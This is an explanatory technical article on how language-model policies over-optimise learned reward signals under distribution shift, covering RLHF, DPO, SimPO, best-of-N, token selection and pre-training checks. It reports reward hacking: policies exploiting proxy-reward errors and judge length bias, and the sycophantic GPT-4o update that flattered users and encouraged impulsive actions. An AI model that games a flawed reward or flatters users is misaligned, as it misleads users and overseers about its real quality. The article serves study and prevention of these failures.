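# Over-optimisation of learned preference signals under distribution shift, and training on selected tokens as a remedy

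## How a model is trained on preferences

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers until it follows instructions. They then have people or another AI model compare pairs of responses, fit a score to those comparisons, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The classic version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

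The score only approximates what people want. If developers train the model too hard to raise the score, or use the score on text unlike the text they fitted it to (distribution shift), the responses can get worse while the score keeps rising. This failure is called over-optimisation. One proposed remedy is to train on only some of the tokens in each response.

### From one comparison to a reward model

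*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's response named Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was correct as of its last update and advice to check a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair, in which GPT-4's response is the chosen one and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected one.

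The label records the choice but not the reason for it. GPT-4's answer was right, but it was also much longer and more careful in tone, and a score fitted to thousands of such pairs can learn to reward length as easily as correctness. Developers accept this because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

To turn comparisons into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the difference in rewards:

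$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give $y_c$ a 50% chance of being preferred, while a reward higher by 1 gives it 73% and a reward higher by 3 gives it 95%. A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on differences between responses. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it, and a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

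### Training the policy against the reward model

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

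The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, and the number $\beta$ sets its strength. The drift is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions match. If every response from the policy were $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the divergence would be one nat. In practice, developers sample responses from the policy, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. The measure is asymmetric, so the penalty is large when the policy often produces responses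 that are very unlikely under the reference policy, but mild when it only stops producing some of the reference policy's usual responses.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest edition September 2026) describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF.

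In our example, the policy writes new answers to the question about the president, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (most often PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The original two answers helped train the reward model but are not used in this stage, where the reward model scores text that no annotator has seen.

The objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one expectation, divide by $-\beta$, and what remains to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted copy of the reference policy, plus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is that reweighted copy:

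$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^2$, about 7, when $\beta = 0.5$, and by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, when $\beta = 0.1$. The tilt applies equally to reward that an answer deserves and reward that comes from an error in the reward model, so at a low $\beta$ small errors have very large effects.

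### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. They solved the tilt equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)$$

Now substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What is left depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so developers can fit the policy itself to the preference pairs. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its loss for one pair is

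$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is DPO's implicit reward. It is a learned preference signal just as much as a separate reward model is, although it lives inside the policy. A language model produces a response one token at a time, and the log-probability of the whole is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The implicit reward therefore splits into a sum as well:

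$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

We can calculate the loss by hand if we shorten the two answers to "Cyril Ramaphosa." and "Jacob Zuma." The following log-probabilities are invented values for a point partway through training.

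| Response | Token | Reference policy | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Cyril | −2.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| | Ram | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| | aphosa | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| | full stop | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| | **Sum** | **−3.0** | **−2.0** | **+1.0** |
| Rejected | Jacob | −1.0 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| | Zuma | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| | full stop | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| | **Sum** | **−1.5** | **−3.0** | **−1.5** |

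With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are +0.10 and −0.15, a margin of 0.25. Then $\sigma(0.25) = 0.562$ and the loss is $-\log 0.562 = 0.576$. The loss has fallen from $\log 2 = 0.693$ at the start of training, when the policy equalled the reference policy and the margin was zero. The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-0.25) = 0.44$. This weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers the loss a little more, however well the policy already orders the pair.

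The loss also depends only on the margin. Had the chosen response's log-ratio been −1.0 and the rejected response's −3.5, the loss would have been the same 0.576, although the policy would now be less likely than at the start to give the right answer. Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO training, where both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more. The lost probability must go to responses outside the pair, which nobody has compared. How much harm this does is not well understood. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is much simpler.

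### What the token scores mean

In the table, "Cyril" accounts for most of the chosen response's score and "Jacob" for nearly all of the rejected one's. The remaining tokens are almost entirely predictable. If real responses show the same pattern, developers might train on only the few tokens that matter, which is the idea behind token selection.

There is some evidence that the token scores can locate errors in a response. *From r to Q\** (2024) reports a small test in which the researchers altered a response so that it named a higher-level job and a correspondingly higher salary, then coloured each token by its score under a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. The tokens of the false statements stood out, while scores elsewhere stayed about level. The test was qualitative, so it does not show how often the scores locate errors.

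Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, prove that DPO fits a token-level reward whose sum matches the response-level reward, assuming that the response's reward is a sum over tokens. In their derivation, each token's reward equals its log-ratio (times $\beta$) plus the change in expected future return from one token to the next. These changes cancel over the whole response but not for a single token, so the log-ratios are one of several reasonable ways to divide the credit among tokens that would fit the same preferences. The division of credit also changes during training. In a DPO run reported in *Se-DPO* (2026), the overall ranking of tokens by score size drew closer to the final one, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end.

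### SimPO: an average in place of a ratio

DPO's score measures a change relative to the reference policy, but the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone, so the two can disagree. Earlier in the same run, for example, the policy's log-probability is −2.8 for the chosen answer and −1.8 for the rejected one. The log-ratios are +0.2 and −0.3, so DPO already ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected answer is still more likely per token, with an average log-probability of −0.6 against −0.7. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

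Their alternative, SimPO (simple preference optimisation), uses that average as the score and drops the reference policy:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_r) - \gamma\big)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a summed log-probability. Without the division, a long chosen response starts at a disadvantage, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to compensate. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model's responses became longer and worse. They recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the table's numbers give average log-probabilities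 of −0.5 and −1.0, scores of −1.0 and −2.0, and a loss of $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

SimPO has no KL penalty, explicit or implied. Meng and colleagues report that the divergence stayed low anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate and varied data, but the loss does not guarantee this in other settings. The same limitation applies to the token-selection objectives of Yang and colleagues and of *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which are SimPO-like averages over the selected tokens only.

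### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling they draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, that is, a harder push towards the signal, and the usual formula for the resulting divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by reward and giving each a position $u$ between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N draws then has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ under that density. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is 0.64 nats for N = 4, about 5.9 for N = 1,000, and about 10 for N = 60,000, so a large divergence requires many draws.

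The argument treats responses as a continuum, so no draw repeats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for any N. The formula is accurate when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition at moderate N, but short factual ones may not. For example, the invented reference policy above gives "Jacob Zuma." a probability of about 0.22, so the condition fails even at N = 4.

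Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

### Over-optimisation and overfitting

The proxy reward is the learned score that training raises. The gold reward is a trusted score that stands in for what people want. It can come from fresh human judgements, but Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model that had also labelled the training pairs. In their experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell. Over-optimisation is the regime in which more optimisation raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses essentially this definition. It excludes cases where both rewards rise but the proxy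 reward rises faster, because the policy is still improving, though by less than the increase in the proxy reward.

Overfitting is a different problem from over-optimisation. As Lambert explains it, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, under the same measure. In over-optimisation, the policy improves on the measure, even on new prompts, but the measure itself is wrong. Suppose the reward model has learned from pairs like ours to give high scores to answers that advise checking a current source. A policy trained against it may add that advice to every answer, including answers about arithmetic. Its proxy reward will be high even on unseen prompts, so detecting the problem requires a different score. The two failures can be connected, because a reward model that overfits its pairs is a worse proxy.

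### Three benchmarks and their judges

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most studies of preference training use another language model as the judge. Three benchmarks recur.

- **AlpacaEval 2** has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's response to each with a baseline response that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote.
- **Arena-Hard**, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult prompts from real users, and a judge model compares each response with one from an early GPT-4, in both orders.
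- **MT-Bench**, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 usually grades each answer from 1 to 10.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found biases. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

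Length is the bias that matters most for preference training, because policies readily learn to write more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then recomputes the win rate with the length difference set to zero. The concise and detailed prompts moved this length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The length-controlled win rate is the better figure to read when a study also reports the raw one.

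The correction removes the effect of length but leaves any other bias of the judge in place. This is a problem because the popular preference datasets now also contain mostly labels from strong language models, and Lambert notes that such models tend to favour long text and text like their own. If the labels and the benchmark come from similar models, a policy can raise its win rate by exploiting a bias that both share.

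## Finding out which data has shifted

A learned preference signal is reliable, at best, on text similar to its training data. When the signal is used to train a model, the text it scores can shift away from that data in three ways, and each needs a different response.

As training raises the reward, the policy can begin to produce responses unlike any that labellers compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Developers can address this by collecting labels on the policy's current responses or by limiting how much the policy changes.

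The prompts can change from those the reward model was trained on. A reward model trained on comparisons of summaries may have to score legal advice, and one trained on mathematics problems may have to score answers to much harder ones. This can happen before the policy has changed at all, so a KL penalty gives little protection, and developers need labels on the new prompts.

Researchers call preference pairs off-policy when other models wrote them. In the pair about the South African president, Flan-T5-XXL wrote one answer and GPT-4 the other. Training a third model on that pair with DPO adjusts the probabilities of two answers that the model might never have written. This mismatch exists before training starts, and the usual response is to have the model being trained write new pairs for labelling.

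### Why training amplifies a signal's errors

Suppose that a reference policy gives one of three answers to a prompt: an ordinary one with probability 0.79, a good one with probability 0.20 and an odd one with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy is therefore wrong about only one answer, which the reference policy almost never gives. The exponential tilt from the previous section gives the best policy for each KL coefficient $\beta$:

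| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Odd | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 94% |
| 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 53% | 19% | 0.91 | 0.33 | 49% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 26% | 72% | 1.70 | −0.45 | 2% |

The last column shows how often the proxy correctly ranks two different answers drawn from the policy. The proxy never changes, but its accuracy falls from 94% to 2% because the policy now mostly produces the answer that the proxy is wrong about.

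Nothing in this process has to look for errors, because the tilt acts on undeserved reward as strongly as on deserved reward. At $\beta = 0.25$ the odd answer gains a factor of about 3,000 over the ordinary one, against 55 for the good answer. Differentiating the tilt shows how the mean of any quantity $g$ changes as the penalty weakens:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r)$$

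If $g$ is the true reward, more optimisation helps as long as the true and proxy rewards are positively correlated across the policy's current answers. In the example, the correlation turns negative near $\beta = 0.65$, where the mean true reward peaks at 0.37. The two equal values of 0.33 in the table lie on either side of that peak, so a developer who tried only those two settings might conclude that the extra optimisation was harmless.

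Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, studied the same effect in a setting simple enough for proofs. Each response is a vector of random Gaussian numbers, and its true reward depends only on its position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first learns the direction from noisy scores, then the shape of the reward along it. Higuchi and colleagues judge the network by the true reward of the tilted policy, because a small average error on the reference policy's responses does not guarantee a good policy. In the three-answer example, the proxy's mean squared error is 0.09 under the reference policy and about 6.5 under the policy at $\beta = 0.25$.

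The proposed remedy is to weight the training examples exponentially by reward, so that the network fits the high-reward region more closely. With this weighting, the network provably can learn the direction if $\beta$ stays above a constant threshold at that stage, however many dimensions the data has. Developers can lower $\beta$ afterwards, but this increases the harm from learning errors as well as the potential reward, so only a limited range of $\beta$ is safe. The range is narrower when the weights come from an imperfect proxy, as they would in practice. The analysis supports starting with a strong KL penalty and relaxing it later. Developers cannot use it to choose $\beta$ for a language model, because the model's responses are not Gaussian vectors and its labels are usually comparisons.

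### How much accuracy a reward model loses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the effects of prompts and responses. They tested a reward model trained on English summaries after translating the test prompts, the test responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They also measured calibration. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

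| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating responses did more harm than translating prompts. In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With light edits to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy edits, confidence fell too, and the ECE ended up lower than on unedited text. A low ECE does not make a reward model useful, since a model that always assigns 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Lightly edited text is also probably closer to the output of a policy under a KL penalty, so the overconfidence is the greater concern. The exact numbers matter less,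 since they come from one older reward model, and LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random edits resemble any real shift.

The size of a distribution shift is a poor predictor of how much it harms a reward model. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) covers 69 distribution shifts, and its LLaMA reward models did well on the most extreme ones. This was partly because they favoured text that is predictable to a language model, and good answers are often predictable. The same tendency made them fail on carefully built cases, such as prompts that offered the model $100 for answering incorrectly.

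The effect of a shift also depends on the type of reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared separate reward models with DPO's implicit reward, using the same six language models and the same preference data for both. The separate reward models were more robust to paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which neither had seen in training. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two learn. A separate reward model scores a summary vector of the whole response, and responses with the same meaning tend to have similar vectors. Training an implicit reward raises the probability of particular tokens, which may not raise the reward of a paraphrase that uses other tokens.

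Razin and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must also be able to generate good answers. On a graph puzzle (finding a route that visits every point once and returns to the start), their implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, although it could not produce a single valid route. When using DPO, it is useful to test the implicit reward on reworded responses, since a policy in training can easily change the wording of its responses without changing their meaning.

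Public benchmarks do not replace such tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies against several reward models and compared the resulting gains in a trusted reward. A reward model's accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted the gain far better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the gain. The trusted reward was itself a reward model, but the trends for the accuracy measures held when another reward model took its place.

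### When the policy drifts

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data of the same kind may not help. A reward model can rarely represent human preferences exactly, so fitting it involves trading accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. If all the response pairs come from the starting policy, even unlimited data leads to the best approximation for that policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

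Their correction reuses the old labels but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the policy that generated the pairs. After every 100,000 training samples, the method refits the reward model with these weights and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with this method.

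It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate comparison of single runs, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model already reached 67.5%. Raw weights vary widely between pairs, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which would turn even a weight of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. This keeps training stable but leaves the weights nearly equal.

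Others update the reward model on the policy's new responses. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), continually adapting the reward model to the current policy during PPO led to a higher true reward than keeping it fixed. Without some correction, the proxy and true rewards can diverge suddenly, late in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy's reward came from a language model's answers to questions about each response. The policy's accuracy on reasoning problems first improved and then collapsed while its reward kept rising. Using known correct answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy's proxy rating also rose late in training, between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell.

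Drift in the policy's hidden states, the vectors that a network computes internally for each token, might give a warning before quality drops. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that in the deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. Responses with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer rewards. If the policy's hidden states move far from those of the reward model's training responses, the rewards may therefore have become unreliable. Huang and colleagues also derive a theoretical bound on reward error, which contains a term that grows with this kind of shift.

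R2M uses the policy's hidden states to correct the reward model. At each step, it feeds the latest hidden states into the reward model's scoring layer, then updates that layer on new pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. With one reinforcement-learning algorithm, RLOO, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points. But the reward model labels these pairs, so a response that it wrongly scores highest is labelled as the preferred one. The bound for R2M also keeps the shift term at full size and shrinks only the other term.

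Huang and colleagues did not test hidden-state drift as an alarm, and nobody has established a threshold at which to stop training. Anyone trying it would need to run both the old and the new responses through the frozen reference policy, because the current policy's hidden states would change with its weights even if its responses stayed the same. A large distance between the two sets of hidden states shows only that the new responses are unfamiliar, and the reward model may still rank them correctly.

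LeVine and colleagues tried a simpler score, $-\log(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$, which needs only the two rewards in a pair. A higher value suggests unfamiliar text. The score separated translated from English responses only moderately well. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 71% of the translated ones. The score is particularly poor for use during policy training, because training raises the rewards, which lowers the score and makes the text look more familiar.

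### When the prompts change

Real prompts vary considerably. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided real conversations with OpenAI models by date, user group and place. They fine-tuned models on one part of the data, tested them on prompts from another, and compared them with models whose training prompts matched the test prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text on which values near 0 mean little overlap, averaged 0.54 between time periods and 0.05 between places. The loss rates do not carry over to reward models, because the tested models were fine-tuned on example answers, but reward models receive prompts from the same changing users.

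*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports an experiment that helps to separate the effects of changed prompts from those of a drifting policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI and tested the company's own judge, a language model that estimates the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and used it as the reward for training a small Qwen model. Over the 25,600 answers this policy wrote in training, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. The calibrated judge's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so policy drift did little harm in this run.

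They then trained the same starting model only on problems that it mostly failed. On these problems, the judge went from slightly cautious to overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. It could still tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The judge was also overconfident on code, where only 74% of the answers to which it gave a probability above 0.9 were right. Refitting the calibration on 100 labelled code answers cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend the same for hard mathematics problems but did not test it there. Each result comes from a single short training run, so a longer one might still have exposed errors that the policy could exploit.

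This seems to conflict with the translation experiment, in which changed prompts did little damage. That is probably because translating a prompt barely changes how hard the response is to judge. Difficulty also mattered in *SCOPE* (2026), which let a judge abstain from doubtful comparisons and set the threshold so that at most 10% of its remaining verdicts would be wrong. A threshold set on an easy benchmark allowed error rates of up to 20% on a harder one, while a threshold set on a hard benchmark was stricter than necessary on an easy one. Prompts should therefore match in difficulty as well as topic.

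### When the pairs come from other models

Off-policy pairs cause two problems. A reward model trained on comparisons between weak answers may not have learned the finer distinctions between strong ones. In DPO, the loss can fall just because the policy has become even less likely to write a bad answer it rarely wrote anyway.

Reweighting is difficult for public datasets with answers from many models, because Ackermann and colleagues' weights require the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, which is often unknown. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this problem by weighting DPO's loss with only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this correction is exact only if the original model gave every response the same probability. In their tests, WPO beat DPO on a summarisation task with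 the smallest model (47.0% against 43.7%) but did slightly worse on a chatbot task with a Qwen model (64.5% against 67.6%).

Generating new pairs is more direct, but how to choose them is an open question. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treated the source of the pairs as a setting to tune. The options were the dataset's own pairs, the best and worst of six responses from the starting model, or two of those six picked at random, each with and without first fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A reward model labelled the new pairs. Contrary to common belief, DPO did better with random pairs than with best-and-worst pairs in several cases. New pairs also bring in the errors of whatever labels them, so a developer may fix a mismatch in the responses but end up with worse labels.

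### A failure that grows while success rises

Checks of a reward model's accuracy and of the policy's success rate can both miss over-optimisation. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this by training a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's own record of success was the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

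Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time (a measure called AUROC). For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and the rest were mostly attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognise.

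By the covariance formula, light optimisation makes a type of outcome more common if its average reward is higher than the policy's overall average. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, so both became more common and the other failures became rarer. The same thing happens in the three-answer example between $\beta = \infty$ and $\beta = 1$, where the odd answer becomes five times as common while the mean true reward rises. This is not yet over-optimisation by the definition in the previous section, because the gold reward is still rising. A gold reward averaged over all responses would therefore not reveal that wrong-drawer failures or the odd answer had become more common.

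Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check: sample the untrained policy, label its outcomes by type, score them with the reward model, and compare the averages. A failure should be compared with the outcomes it can replace. In a second task, stacking a cube, the robot chose between two cubes by position, so stacks of the wrong cube competed with stacks of the right one. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The prediction was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. The effect also occurred on a physical robot.

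These are two robot tasks, and language model responses are harder to sort into a few types. However, Luo and colleagues note that Shapira and colleagues (2026) derived the same mathematical condition for sycophancy in language models (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily) and confirmed its direction with best-of-N sampling.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

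The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

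The case is good evidence that the usual checks can miss a serious change in behaviour. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and it launched the model anyway.

The evidence about the cause is much weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, or a curve in which a proxy reward rises while a gold reward falls. It is also unclear whether any data had shifted. Users may have given high ratings to the answers they liked at the time. If so, the signal accurately measured short-term approval, which was the wrong target, and fresh ratings of the same kind would not have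 fixed that.

### Checks to run before training

All of these checks use the policy as it is before training, and most need only a few hundred trusted labels.

1. **Trace the preference pairs.** Record which model wrote each response. Compute the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses under the starting policy, and do the same for the policy's own responses to those prompts. If the dataset's responses are far less likely, try pairs written by the policy as well, and compare the results.

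2. **Compare the prompts.** Measure the overlap between the prompts behind the signal and those planned for training and deployment, with MAUVE or a similar tool. Two random halves of a single set show what value to expect when nothing has shifted. Compare difficulty separately, for example by the share of prompts on which the starting policy fails.

3. **Label a fresh sample.** Draw pairs of responses from the starting policy on the planned prompts, have a trusted judge compare them, and measure the signal's accuracy and calibration for each type of prompt. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so small differences between prompt types mean little. Include some reworded responses if the signal is an implicit reward.

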